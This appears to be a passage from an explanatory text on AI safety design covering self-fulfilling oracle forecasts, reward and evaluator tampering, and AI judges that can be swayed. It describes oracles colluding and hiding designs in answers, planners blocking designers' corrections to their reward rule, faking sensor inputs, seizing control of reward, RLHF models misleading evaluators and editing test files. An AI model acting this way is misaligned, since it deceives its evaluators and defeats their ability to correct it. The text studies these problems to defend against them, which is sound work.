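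Retraining also ends at a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues study a forecaster that repeatedly fits a new model to the data produced under the old one. If the bank system starts out silent, runs occur in 40% of weeks, so it switches to "calm" and stays there. If it starts with "run", it stays with "run". At the weaker bank, where silence leads to a run with probability 0.55, a system that starts out silent switches to "run" and stays there. The counterfactual oracle gives the forecast that the first round of retraining from silence would give. It can't drift any further, because it never learns from weeks in which people read its forecast.

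Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is smooth and strongly curved and the data respond only mildly to changes in the model. Under similar conditions, all stable and optimal models lie close together. The bank example doesn't meet these conditions, since changing one word moves the chance of a run from 0.3 to 0.9. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (*Outside the Echo Chamber*, 2021) point out that stable models can be far from optimal, and develop algorithms that directly minimise the loss after deployment. For the bank forecaster, minimising that loss means forecasting "run".

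Even when only one forecast is stable, the forecast with the lowest expected error can be dishonest. In a version of Perdomo and colleagues' biased coin example, publishing a forecast f for heads makes the chance of heads 0.6 + 0.2f. A forecast of 0.75 makes the chance exactly 0.75, and its expected squared error is 0.1875. A forecast of 0.83 makes the chance about 0.77, so it is wrong, but its expected squared error is only 0.183 because the coin has become easier to predict. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show that score-maximising reports generally differ from what the forecaster believes. They call a report a *fixed point* if it matches the forecaster's beliefs once it has been made, as 0.75 does. When a question has two possible outcomes and the forecast has limited influence, they can design scoring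 rules whose best reports come arbitrarily close to a fixed point, but this is impossible with more than two outcomes.

There may also be several fixed points. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes describe a question where forecasting an 80% chance of A would make that forecast true, and so would forecasting 30%. An oracle that maximises its expected score picks 80%, because an outcome is easier to predict when its probability is further from 50%. An oracle that reports its honest probabilities doesn't favour either forecast. Rubi and Johannes think training might well produce the honest oracle, since it has less to calculate and scores just as well wherever forecasts don't affect outcomes.

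In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) would give the choice among fixed points to a separate program, which uses explicit criteria that people can audit. The predictor itself treats the published forecast as set from outside. If there is no fixed point, the program can publish a forecast that is close to one. A rule preferring fewer bank runs would choose "calm" at both banks. The rule would still rest on a judgement about which outcome is better, but people could read that judgement and dispute it.

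### What hiding answers costs

The oracle learns only from erasures, which are rare. Estimating how often runs follow silence to within about 0.1 takes around 100 hidden weeks, or 10,000 forecasts if the designers hide one in a hundred. Hiding more would speed up learning but leave more users without an answer. Rubi and Johannes call the procedure expensive and slow. Records from before the oracle existed would be easier to obtain, but they come from a world where people were not used to receiving its forecasts. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) avoids real erasures. Its oracle chooses the answer that would do best in a model of the world where nobody reads it. Every user then gets an answer, but the answers are only as good as the model's predictions of what happens when a forecast goes unread.

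A second drawback is that the answer predicts what would happen if nobody read it, so it can be wrong once people do. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, the companies earned fixed profits from 0 to 25. If people saw it, a company's profit was 70% of that amount plus 60% of the prediction. The network's error fell to zero when the prediction was hidden, but not when people saw it. For a company that would earn 6 on its own, the trained network predicts 6, and the company earns 7.8 if people see the prediction.

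A prediction of 10.5 would have come true, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. Retraining on the published cases would converge on that figure. But the company would earn 75% more than it would have without a forecast, so in this case the accurate prediction also has more influence.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that people hope to prove forecasts of risk wrong by acting on them. If an engineer warns that a bridge will collapse and the city repairs it, a score based on what happened would count the warning as a mistake. A counterfactual oracle gets full credit for such a warning, because it is scored only when nobody reads its answer. Readers have to know that the answer describes what happens if nobody reads it, or they will be misled by taking it as a plain forecast.

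Some questions cannot be answered usefully under this scoring. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work, where the answer is informative only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure, without having seen the oracle's opinion. If the bank asked which of three announcements would best reassure depositors, and then made no announcement in the hidden weeks, all three answers would score the same. Erasure also cuts every path through readers, including those a designer would want to credit. If a warning leads the bank to raise money in time, the oracle gets no credit for that effect.

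### A short list of allowed answers

For questions like these, Armstrong and O'Rourke offer a second design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*. People read its answers and act on them, and the reward depends on what follows, but the oracle can choose only from a list of answers that the designers believe to be safe. The list might be "yes" and "no", or every message too short to convey a dangerous idea. To find the most promising of several research projects, they suggest funding the oracle's choice alongside one picked at random and rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice does. The reward must cover only one answer at a time, because otherwise the oracle might give a series of individually harmless answers that are dangerous together.

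This design limits the damage an answer can do but leaves the incentive in place. The bank system is already a low-bandwidth oracle, with only three outputs, and it still causes a run. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that such an oracle can make its own answer true, and recommend asking it only questions whose outcome doesn't depend on the answer being known, or questions that are *top answer preserving*. With ∅ for a blank answer, this means that

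$$\arg\max_{o'} E[R(o') \mid o = \varnothing] = \arg\max_{o'} E[R(o')],$$

so that the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle speaks. The original bank fails this test, because "calm" is best if the system stays silent and "run" is best if it speaks. The weaker bank passes, because "run" is best either way. Yet publishing "run" there makes a run much more likely, so a question can pass the test and still be harmful to ask.

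### Several oracles at once

An erasure hides only one oracle's answer. If the operators then ask a second oracle the same question and read its reply, the first oracle's score comes from a world that did receive a forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking again after an erasure. Rubi and Johannes doubt that people would obey, since operators want answers and could easily repeat a question in different words without noticing. If the bank's operators ask again in more than half of the hidden weeks, get the same forecast from the same system, and publish it, then always forecasting "run" scores better than always forecasting "calm".

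Two labs can undo the design without breaking any rule. Suppose each runs a counterfactual oracle, and depositors read both forecasts. When one lab hides its forecast, the other's is almost always public. If the second oracle forecasts "run", the first is scored in a world where a run has probability close to 0.9, so its best forecast is also "run", and the same holds in reverse. Both forecasting "calm" is equally self-sustaining. Neither oracle has an ICI on the depositors, because depositors never see its forecast in the weeks when it is scored. Rubi and Johannes describe the same dynamic between two labs' oracles that forecast semiconductor prices. Each keeps adjusting to the other until the process reaches a fixed point or runs out of computing power.

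A comment under *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* says the problem arises because the labs don't share a random draw. Sharing one works, but the weeks in which the two oracles' forecasts are hidden must mostly overlap. If the other oracle forecasts "run" and is also hidden in a fraction c of the first oracle's hidden weeks, a run follows with probability 0.9 − 0.5c. The first oracle switches to "calm" only if c is above 0.8.

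The problem is worse if the oracles reason about each other. *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* considers systems that cooperate without communicating, each expecting the other to reason as it does. Each oracle could include in its answer the design of a hostile AI that would give the *other* oracle the maximum reward. If people read the first answer and build the AI while the second answer is hidden, the second oracle gets that reward, and the first can expect the same in return. The design could be hidden in the last digits of a number, where it would barely reduce the answer's accuracy. In the bank example, each oracle would reason that if it forecasts "run", so will the other, and would then prefer 0.9 to 0.7, as a system with no erasures does. The path test misses this because it treats the other oracle's answer as fixed. According to the post, such cooperation isn't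 automatic and depends on how the oracles make decisions and on the security around them.

A commenter in that discussion proposes that each oracle should predict a world in which every computation with the same logical structure as its own outputs nothing. Each would then act as if it were the only oracle. The commenter concedes that such computations may be hard to define formally.

Rubi and Johannes conclude that avoiding these fixed points requires predicting a world where oracles do not and cannot exist. Nobody knows how to train for that, because no real case can be used to score the predictions. The answers would also be less useful for some purposes. Rubi and Johannes suggest that a world without AI might still produce good research on AI safety, but not good policies for delaying the deployment of advanced AI. They also propose a milder alternative if removing the oracle would simply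 lead people to consult another. The oracle would predict a world in which it had been replaced by a much simpler predictor with a fixed set of probabilities. Somebody still has to choose those probabilities, and they warn against letting the oracle do it.

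## Evaluator tampering: where it sits in the diagram

The *evaluator* is whatever turns an answer into a score, such as a person, a test program or a later measurement. It is part of the world, so the diagram needs nodes for it. An automatic system still scores the counterfactual oracle's answers when they are hidden from readers, and an oracle that could alter that system could get the full reward for any answer.

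### The parts of an evaluator

So far, the bank diagram has had an arrow straight from the outcome to the score. Suppose instead that a news feed reports each week whether the bank had a run, and a program applies a scoring rule to the forecast and the report. The designers occasionally review the scores and correct the rule. The diagram now has separate nodes for the report, the rule, the corrections and the score.

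In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) consider a system that learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, and ask which of these parts it could gain by influencing. They treat tampering with the rule and tampering with the feedback that trains it as one problem, because both change the rule, and tampering with the rule's inputs as a separate problem.

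| What the system alters | Example at the bank | Path that allows an ICI |
|---|---|---|
| the scoring rule | it rewrites the program so that every forecast scores 1 | forecast → rule → score |
| the feedback that trains the rule | it misleads the designers about which forecasts were good | forecast → corrections → rule → score |
| the rule's inputs | it gets the news feed to report a run that never happened | forecast → report → score |

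Altering the inputs may take no technical skill. If a reporter sees the forecast "run" and announces a run without checking, "run" scores 1 instead of 0.9, whatever the depositors do.

A self-fulfilling forecast that frightens depositors into a bank run is not tampering in any of these senses, because the report is correct and the rule works as its designers wrote it. An evaluator fully protected from tampering would therefore still reward the forecast. A path-specific objective that protects only the depositors does not block any of the three tampering paths in the table.

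Influence on the rule isn't always tampering either. The designers expect the rule to change when they correct it, and a system might properly prompt a correction by asking a question. Everitt and colleagues therefore define tampering relative to the conditions under which the designers expect the rule to end up as they intend, typically that the system doesn't edit the program or interfere with the feedback. For inputs, the designers need an intended range of variation. A robot that turns its head changes what its camera shows, which is within the normal range, but taping a picture over the lens is outside it. The diagram contains none of these conditions, so it can show that influencing the rule might benefit the system, but the designers have to specify which influence counts as tampering.

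The paper's running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The rule has one number for rocks and one for diamonds, and each is either +1 or −1. The designers want diamonds, but the rule starts with the wrong numbers, +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects both numbers. The agent can also flip either number itself by standing on a particular tile.

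With two rocks and one diamond to collect, the agent can get a reward of at most 1 per step under the corrected rule and at most 2 under the mistaken one. If both numbers are +1, it can get 3. An agent that maximises the reward it receives therefore sets both numbers to +1 and collects everything.

### Judging the future by today's rule

One remedy is to have the system judge its predicted future by the rule it has now. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code. If k is the present step, m the last step, $S_t$ the state of the world at step t and $\Theta_t$ the rule in force then, the system maximises

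$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k) \quad\text{instead of}\quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t).$$

This removes the arrow from each future rule to the reward. The system no longer gains by installing a rule that rewards everything, because today's rule scores the results and the system can't change it retroactively.

One path through the rule remains. Next week's rule also determines what the system will *do* next week, and today's rule judges the consequences:

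action now → next rule → next action → next state → reward

A system that takes this path into account has a reason to keep its rule as it is. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems would protect their goals for this reason. The path disappears if the system instead plans as though it will use today's rule to choose every later action, because that assumption removes the arrow from the next rule to the next action.

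Suppose the bank system will forecast again next week. The designers plan to replace the present rule, which scores forecasts against what happens, with one that scores them against what would have happened if the system had stayed silent. The system can allow the change, give up 0.1 of its score to block it, or give up 0.1 to install a rule that always gives a score of 1. The table shows the value of each choice to three kinds of planner.

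| Planner | Let the change through | Block it | Install "always 1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| maximises whatever score it will receive | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| uses today's rule, and foresees that next week it will follow the rule then in force | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.43 |
| uses today's rule, and plans as if it will always follow it | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

For the planner in the middle row, the new rule is worth 0.7 because it would lead to the forecast "calm" next week. Under "always 1" all outputs score the same, so the table uses a random choice among the three. The planner in the bottom row expects to forecast "run" next week whatever happens to the rule.

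The first planner tampers to get an easy score. The second has no incentive to do that, but it blocks the designers' correction, so in the grid it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. The third allows the correction and then gathers diamonds.

The third planner is *indifferent* to changes in its rule, so it won't resist the designers, but it also won't give up any reward to protect the rule from a fault or an intruder. In the table, only the 0.1 penalty stops it from blocking the change. Without the penalty, the two choices would tie, and if a useful action also blocked the change, the planner would take it. Everitt and colleagues say that the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the rule from accidents or to let the user change it.

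The training algorithm may determine this without anyone intending it. Q-learning estimates an action's value assuming that the best available action will follow, and the analyses that Everitt and colleagues cite suggest that it may be naturally indifferent. SARSA uses the action the system takes next, and some variants may naturally preserve the rule.

Indifference also requires that the rule affect the world only through the system's own actions. If depositors could see the scoring rule and trusted forecasts more under some rules than others, the system would gain by changing the rule. For the preserving planner, changes to the rule must also carry no information about the world. Otherwise, the planner might provoke a correction to see how the designers react.

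### A rule the system cannot influence

An indifferent system doesn't prepare for corrections. In the grid, it may push rocks into the goal area and later have to remove them when the user corrects the rule. Everitt and colleagues describe two alternatives that let a system plan for corrections without gaining from interfering with them. Both are *uninfluenceable*, meaning that the system's actions don't change the rule it can expect to learn.

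In *direct learning*, the score depends on the rule that the designers intend, which the system treats as an unknown fact that no action can affect. The implemented rule and its arrow to the score are removed from the diagram. Corrections become evidence about the intended rule. They can affect the score only through the system's own later choices, so the only ICI on them is to make them more informative. In the grid, an agent that trusts the user's corrections goes to the user as soon as it can.

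Nobody observes the intended rule directly, so the designers have to write a formula for how corrections relate to it. Suppose the formula assumes that a correction is right nine times in ten, whoever typed it. A correction that the system typed itself would then move its belief in a rule from even odds to nine to one. An error in the formula can therefore reintroduce feedback tampering. The opposite error leads the system to dismiss real corrections as uninformative. Even with a correct formula, a system that seeks information may do so harmfully, for example by forcibly interrogating the user.

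The other alternative scores the system with a *counterfactual* rule, the one the designers would have arrived at if the system had followed a fixed, safe policy. This rule comes from a second copy of the world, as the score does for the counterfactual oracle, and the safe policy serves as the default action. The diagram no longer has an arrow from the actual rule to the score, and it has no path from the system's actions to the counterfactual rule.

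Armstrong and O'Rourke, who designed the oracle, developed rewards of this kind in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017). They consider a system that should maximise one reward if some event happens and another if it doesn't. They prove that the system maximises the appropriate reward if the event is certain to happen, or certain not to, whatever the system does. So their method gives the behaviour the designers wanted when the system has no influence over the event.

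A counterfactual rule needs no formula if the system can learn from experience how the designers make corrections, and if they would make them the same way under the safe policy. But the system may ignore corrections that the safe policy would never have prompted. Suppose the safe policy at the bank is to stay silent. If the designers see a forecast start a panic and rewrite the rule in response, the system can ignore the change, because no forecast would have started a panic if it had stayed silent.

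Everitt and colleagues propose combining these methods with indifference. The system would learn an uninfluenceable rule but be indifferent to changes in the learning process, so the designers could switch off the learning if it went wrong.

### Faked inputs

None of these methods protects the rule's inputs. Even with exactly the right rule, a system gains if the news feed reports whatever the system forecast. In a second version of the grid, the agent and the rule both see only four tiles near the agent, and the agent can add a fake diamond to its view by visiting a particular tile. Its best plan is to fake four diamonds and then walk to the goal area.

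Sharing observations between the agent and its evaluator is a partial safeguard against tampering, because an agent that covers its own camera can no longer see where it is going. The safeguard disappears if the evaluator has its own source of information. For example, if a bank's evaluator scores a forecaster using a news feed that the forecaster never reads, the forecaster loses nothing when the feed is wrong.

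One solution is a rule that depends on the whole history of observations and actions. It could reward only the one sequence known to complete the task, which in the grid is a step up, some steps to the right and then a stop. Everitt and colleagues point out that such a rule exists whenever some fixed policy does the task reliably. It has little practical use, because anyone who could write it could usually write the policy directly.

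The other solution, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, is to have the rule score the system's *beliefs* about the world. This removes the direct arrow from observations to the score, so observations affect the score only through the beliefs the system forms from them. An agent that has taped a picture of a diamond over its camera doesn't believe there is a diamond there, so it gets no reward for the picture.

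Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) proves this for a simple case. The system scores 1 if its action matches a hidden true-or-false variable in its own model of the world, so its expected score is the probability it assigns to its chosen answer. If a working sensor would leave it 99% sure, it expects 0.99 with the sensor intact and 0.5 with the sensor corrupted and no other evidence, so it leaves the sensor alone.

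Scoring beliefs leaves the rule and the feedback open to tampering, so Everitt and colleagues combine it with the current-rule method. Scoring beliefs also adds a new target for tampering, the model that produces the beliefs. One model might record 90% confidence in an event as (0.9, 0.1) and a later one as (0.1, 0.9), so the same rule would reward opposite behaviour after the change. The designers again must choose between a system that preserves its model and one that is indifferent to changes in it. The rule must also interpret the beliefs correctly, or the system can gain from the misinterpretation.

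Designers could instead isolate or encrypt the evaluator. Everitt and colleagues don't expect this to keep working as systems become more capable, so they aim to remove the incentive to tamper. Someone would still have to write a good rule, because a system can exploit a badly written one without touching the evaluator.

### Would an advanced system intervene?

Everitt and colleagues start from a system that maximises the reward it receives. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that a system trying to work out what its reward stands for would intervene too.

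In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with an imaginary box that displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and a computer passes it to the system as a reward. Everything the system has seen fits both the theory that the reward is the number on the box and the theory that it is the number the camera reads. The system could test them by holding a card with "1" on it in front of the camera. The reward would be 1, as the camera theory predicts.

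Suppose the box shows 0.5, the system expects 1,000 more rewards, and running the test reduces the total reward by 0.01. If the camera theory is right, the card raises the total reward by 500. A system that gives this theory a probability of only 0.0001 expects to gain 0.05, so the test is worth running. With one reward left, the expected gain is 0.00005 and the test isn't worth running. Cohen and colleagues discuss this kind of short-sightedness, or *myopia*, as one way to avoid the problem, along with imitating people, aversion to risk and several others, but they have concerns about all of them.

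The argument needs several premises, and each is open to an objection.

The most disputed premise is that the system treats reward as information about its goal and then chooses actions to obtain more reward. Alex Turner (TurnTrout) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward changes a network during training without becoming what the network pursues. By his definition, a reward optimiser would reliably choose getting the reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward, and he doesn't expect trained networks to pursue reward as their main goal. A note added in 2023 limits the essay to methods that adjust a network's behaviour directly, without a model that predicts consequences. The objection therefore doesn't cover the planners in the bank table, which choose actions by predicted score.

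The system also has to think of the camera theory. Critics mostly grant that it would, but deny that it would act on the theory. One compares the system to a monk who knows that a drug would feel wonderful and refuses it because it would change what he wants. Cohen replied that an agent that seeks reward for some deeper reason still seeks reward. But someone who plays a video game for the challenge also tries for a high score, and may not want to get one by cheating.

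Evidence from current systems doesn't settle this dispute. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation that July seemed interested mainly in how the evaluation's scorer worked. We would expect this interest if Cohen's argument is right, but habits learned in training could also produce it.

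Another premise is that the system has no strong initial leaning towards the box theory. Training might create one, since people ordinarily take a gauge to be about the thing it measures. In the example, the test would not be worth running if the camera theory had a probability below 0.00002. Nobody knows whether training produces leanings that strong.

The test also has to put little reward at risk, which may not be possible if people are watching. A shutdown would lose the system all its future reward, which is 500. Even a one in ten thousand chance that the test leads to a shutdown would reduce its expected reward by 0.05, which cancels the expected gain.

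Some available action must also give the system control of its reward. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, a summary of the paper, accepts that a system with a restricted set of actions doesn't meet this condition, but says that internet access could give it many more actions. Restricting actions helps less when other people pass on what the system says. The bank forecaster has only three outputs, but one of them is enough to give it control of its reward if the reporter copies it.

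Finally, the system has to overcome people who try to stop it. The premise is that an advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one if winning is possible, and Towards AI compares this to playing Go against AlphaGo. But Cohen notes in the interview that AlphaGo was given the rules of its game, whereas a system acting in the real world has to learn what its actions do. AlphaGo's strength at Go is therefore weak evidence that such a system would win a contest whose rules it might have to learn by losing.

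Cohen and Hutter go further in an article for The Decoder, writing that a sufficiently advanced system of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, this conclusion depends on two assumptions, which imply that the system would outcompete people for resources such as energy. Controlling a camera takes little energy, so the system would take the rest only to make its control more secure. If it already assigns a 99.9% probability to keeping control for 1,000 more steps at a reward of 1 each, perfect security would add at most 1 to its expected total reward. A fight with even a 1% chance of losing everything would reduce that total by about 10, so the system would start one only if it was nearly certain to win.

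## Content paths and tampering paths from an answer to its score

The bank forecaster could raise its score by corrupting a news feed or rewriting a program, and a designer can draw the feed and the program as separate nodes between the forecast and its score. Many AI systems have no such separate nodes, because they write an answer that a person or another AI model reads and grades. The answer affects its score only by being read, so good argument and manipulation both act through the same evaluator.

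A *content path* is a causal path by which an answer's merits affect its score. A *tampering path* is one by which an answer changes its score by altering the evaluator or its inputs rather than by being better. The effect of reading an answer is harder to classify than the rewriting of a scoring program, because reading always changes the reader. For example, a clear explanation changes a judge by helping them understand a problem better, and the designers want that change to raise the score.

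### A graded answer

Suppose someone asks whether a bank has enough cash to cover this week's withdrawals, and the correct answer is yes. A judge reads the system's answer and passes or fails it. The answer can affect the result in two ways:

- answer → judge's view of the claim → score
- answer → judge's trust → score

Trust here means how much the judge will believe the system without checking. Its default value is her trust after reading a plain answer. The numbers are invented.

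| Answer | Chance of passing | Chance of passing if trust stays at its default |
|---|---|---|
| correct, stated plainly | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| wrong, in a forceful tone | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| correct, with a checkable proof | 0.95 | 0.80 |

If only the first two rows are available, a system that maximises its pass rate gives the wrong answer, because that answer passes slightly more often. Under a path-specific objective that treats the judge's trust as the delicate state and holds it fixed, the comparison is 0.30 against 0.80, so the system gives the correct answer.

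The third answer cites entries in the bank's ledger that the judge can look up in a minute. She finds them, trusts the answer more, and passes it more often. But that gain of 0.15 also comes through trust, so the cut discards it, and the two correct answers tie at 0.80. If the designers also deduct 0.01 for length, the system learns to leave out the ledger citations.

The designers could replace the single trust node with two, one for trust gained by checking and one for trust gained from tone, and hold only the tone node at its default. The proof would then keep its score of 0.95, and the forceful answer would still score 0.30. But the designers would first have to decide that checking is a legitimate source of trust and tone is not. They would also need a way to measure the two kinds of trust separately in the same reader.

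Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, prove a general version of this loss for systems that make predictions from text. Let X(z) be the text as it would have been if some feature had the value z. A predictor f is *counterfactually invariant* to the feature if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for any two values. In one of their examples, the predictor estimates how many "helpful" votes a product review will get, and the feature is the reviewer's sentiment. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a more detailed review, and the detail helps readers. An invariant predictor must ignore the extra detail because enthusiasm caused it, even if using it would improve predictions everywhere. The same applies to the ledger references. Veitch and colleagues leave the analyst to judge whether a dependence is spurious in each application.

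They also show that nobody can check this invariance directly, because it concerns texts that nobody wrote. A designer can only enforce a statistical pattern that the invariance would produce, and the right pattern depends on how the data were generated. Suppose that 80% of answers in a measured tone are correct, against 40% of forceful ones, because careful writers tend to sound measured. A perfect judge would pass the two groups at those same rates. Forcing equal pass rates for the two tones would make the judge less accurate, but requiring them to be equal among correct answers, and separately among wrong ones, would not.

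### Four ways to draw the line

There are at least four ways to separate content from tampering.

- *By channel.* Whatever the system does through the text of its answer is content. Whatever it does to files, tools or the judge's instructions is tampering.
- *By evaluator state.* An effect is tampering if it runs through a state of the judge, such as trust or mood, that the designers have chosen to hold at its default.
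- *By an ideal evaluator.* An answer deserves the score it would get from an informed judge whom nobody has manipulated.
- *By truth.* An answer earns credit only for the part of its score that depends on its claim being true.

The table applies them to five cases.

| Case | By channel | By evaluator state | By an ideal evaluator | By truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear explanation | credit | credit, except for any trust it earns | credit, if an ideal judge would still need it | credit only for what an explanation of a false claim would not earn |
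| flattery | credit | no credit | no credit | no credit |
| true but frightening fact | credit | credit for the fact, none for the fear | depends on whether fear is a reasonable response | credit if the judge can check it |
| text crafted to fool an AI judge | credit | no credit only if it works through a state on the list | no credit | no credit |
| edited test file | no credit | no credit if the file is on the list | no credit | no credit |

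### The text and everything outside it

The channel criterion is the easiest to enforce. Suppose a system writes a program, finds that it fails the tests, and edits the test file. The path to the score then runs through the file instead of the program's quality. Designers can remove this path by making the file read-only, without assessing the system's motives.

But the criterion permits any manipulation that fits into a text. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 14 AI judges to score mathematical solutions with deliberate mistakes from 0 to 5. They then added a sentence or so that left the mathematics unchanged but, for example, flattered the judge or claimed that an expert had approved the work. The strongest appeal was a claim that the solution matched the judge's own earlier assessments. With one older judge, it raised the average score on one set of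 problems from 3.88 to 4.19, or 8%. Most effects were smaller, and an appeal to pity raised the score in only 7 of 24 combinations of judge and problem set. Larger judges were not much more robust.

The mistaken solutions in that example had already earned 3.88 out of 5 before any appeals were added. Some of that may be fair credit for sound steps, but flattery was probably not the judges' main weakness. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports a cruder weakness, in which some AI judges passed answers with no substance up to 80% of the time, even with a reference answer for comparison.

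The answer and the judge's instructions can also be hard to separate, because an AI judge typically receives both as one stream of text. If the judge follows a sentence in the answer as an instruction, that sentence is both content, because it arrived in the answer, and tampering, because it changed the instructions.

### Which of the judge's states to hold

The evaluator-state criterion applies the path-specific objective to the judge. For a recommender, Carey and colleagues call the resulting score "hypothetical approval under safe preferences", so someone has to decide which preferences count as safe.

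The designers of a judging procedure similarly have to list the states through which an answer may not affect its score. An empty list leaves the ordinary score unchanged. Listing everything that reading changes would leave the judge as she was before she opened the answer, so every answer would get the same score. Useful lists fall between these extremes, and the diagram doesn't show which one to choose.

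Flattery is an easy case, since hardly anyone thinks a judge's mood should affect whether she accepts a claim about a bank's cash. Text crafted to fool an AI judge may be harder, because holding the judge's trust fixed removes the gain only if the text works by raising that trust. The gain survives if the text triggers a "pass" without affecting anything that resembles trust. When the judge is a neural network, its designers may not know which happens.

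### A judge with more time and information

Designers can't have an ideal evaluator, but they can give a real one more time, better access to evidence, or an answer key. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens without such help. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a *reward model* to imitate people's ratings of answers, then trains the answering system to score well with the reward model. Wen and colleagues distinguish whether an answer is correct, whether people with limited time judge it correct, and whether an automatic stand-in for those people gives it a high score, which is the only one of the three that training uses.

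They trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five people then had three minutes for each answer to decide which option was right. In the other task, the model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to test each program.

| Task, and stand-in used for training | Change in human approval, in points | Wrong answers people accepted before training | Wrong answers people accepted after training |
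|---|---|---|---|
| questions, reward model from general preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| programs, the two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. On the question task, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong options. On the programming task, they wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones and still made more mistakes. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on correctness itself, it gave more correct answers, and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

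Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, trace much of this to major bugs. In the full version of their critique, *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, they report that the training code cut passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to 482, so in most cases the model could not have known the right answer. The reward models saw the question, the options and the argument, but not the passage. In a rerun, the trained model chose the same option about 98% of the time.

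Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the passage, switched to a model that could read it, and let it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose along with its reward. When they withheld the passage in this new set-up, accuracy was considerably lower, but it no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing passage may not explain the whole original result. They reran only the version with the general reward model and did not repeat the study with people. They also found that the code cut short about 30% of the programming problems, but they would be somewhat surprised if that accounted for most of the effect in programming.

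Wen and colleagues reply that they withheld the passage deliberately, because people in a hurry cannot check long documents. This fairly describes their own evaluators, who in three minutes could read only about a fifth of a 5,000-token passage at an ordinary speed. But time pressure on evaluators does not explain why the answering model should not see the passage. The experiment is therefore better evidence about evaluators who cannot check than about RLHF in general. If the reward model never sees the passage, its score can depend only on how the argument reads. A designer can see this from the diagram without running an experiment, because no arrow leads from the passage to the reward model.

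Giving a judge more time and access is uncontroversial. Requiring that nobody has manipulated her is circular, because the criterion was meant to define what counts as manipulation. Requiring her to be informed also causes a problem. A judge who already knows the bank's accounts learns nothing from a clear explanation of them, so she might give the same score to an answer with the explanation and one without it. The designers could ask her how much the explanation would help an ordinary reader, but she would then need to know which ways of influencing that reader count as help.

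### Credit that depends on the claim

The truth criterion can be written with potential responses. Let T be whether the claim in answer a is true. The credit for a is its expected score, minus the expected score of the same text if its claim were false:

$$\text{credit}(a) = E[U_a] - E[U_{a,\,T=\text{false}}].$$

In the graded example, suppose a false plain claim passes with probability 0.30. If the bank's ledger did not support the claim, the judge would look up the cited entries, find the mismatch, and pass the answer with probability 0.10.

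| Answer | Chance of passing | Chance for the same text if its claim were false | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct, stated plainly | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| wrong, in a forceful tone | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| correct, with a checkable proof | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.85 |

This ranks the answers correctly, and it also rewards the proof, which was discarded when the path through trust was cut. It works because the judge has a source of information besides the answer, so a change in the facts would change her verdict. Without that source, every answer would get zero credit.

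Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, ran an experiment that allows a similar comparison. They gave 14 AI judges an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and varied only the explanation that came with the answer. The last column below is the difference between the other two.

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Difference, in points |
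|---|---|---|---|
| none | 42.4% | 23.3% | 19.1 |
| plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | 17.1 |
| step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% | 16.9 |
| deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% | 17.3 |

Explanations made the judges accept more answers, both correct and incorrect. Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate a judge's threshold for saying "correct" from the ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They found that explanations lowered the threshold, with no clear change in the ability on average. The judges' overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so a designer who monitored only accuracy would have noticed little.

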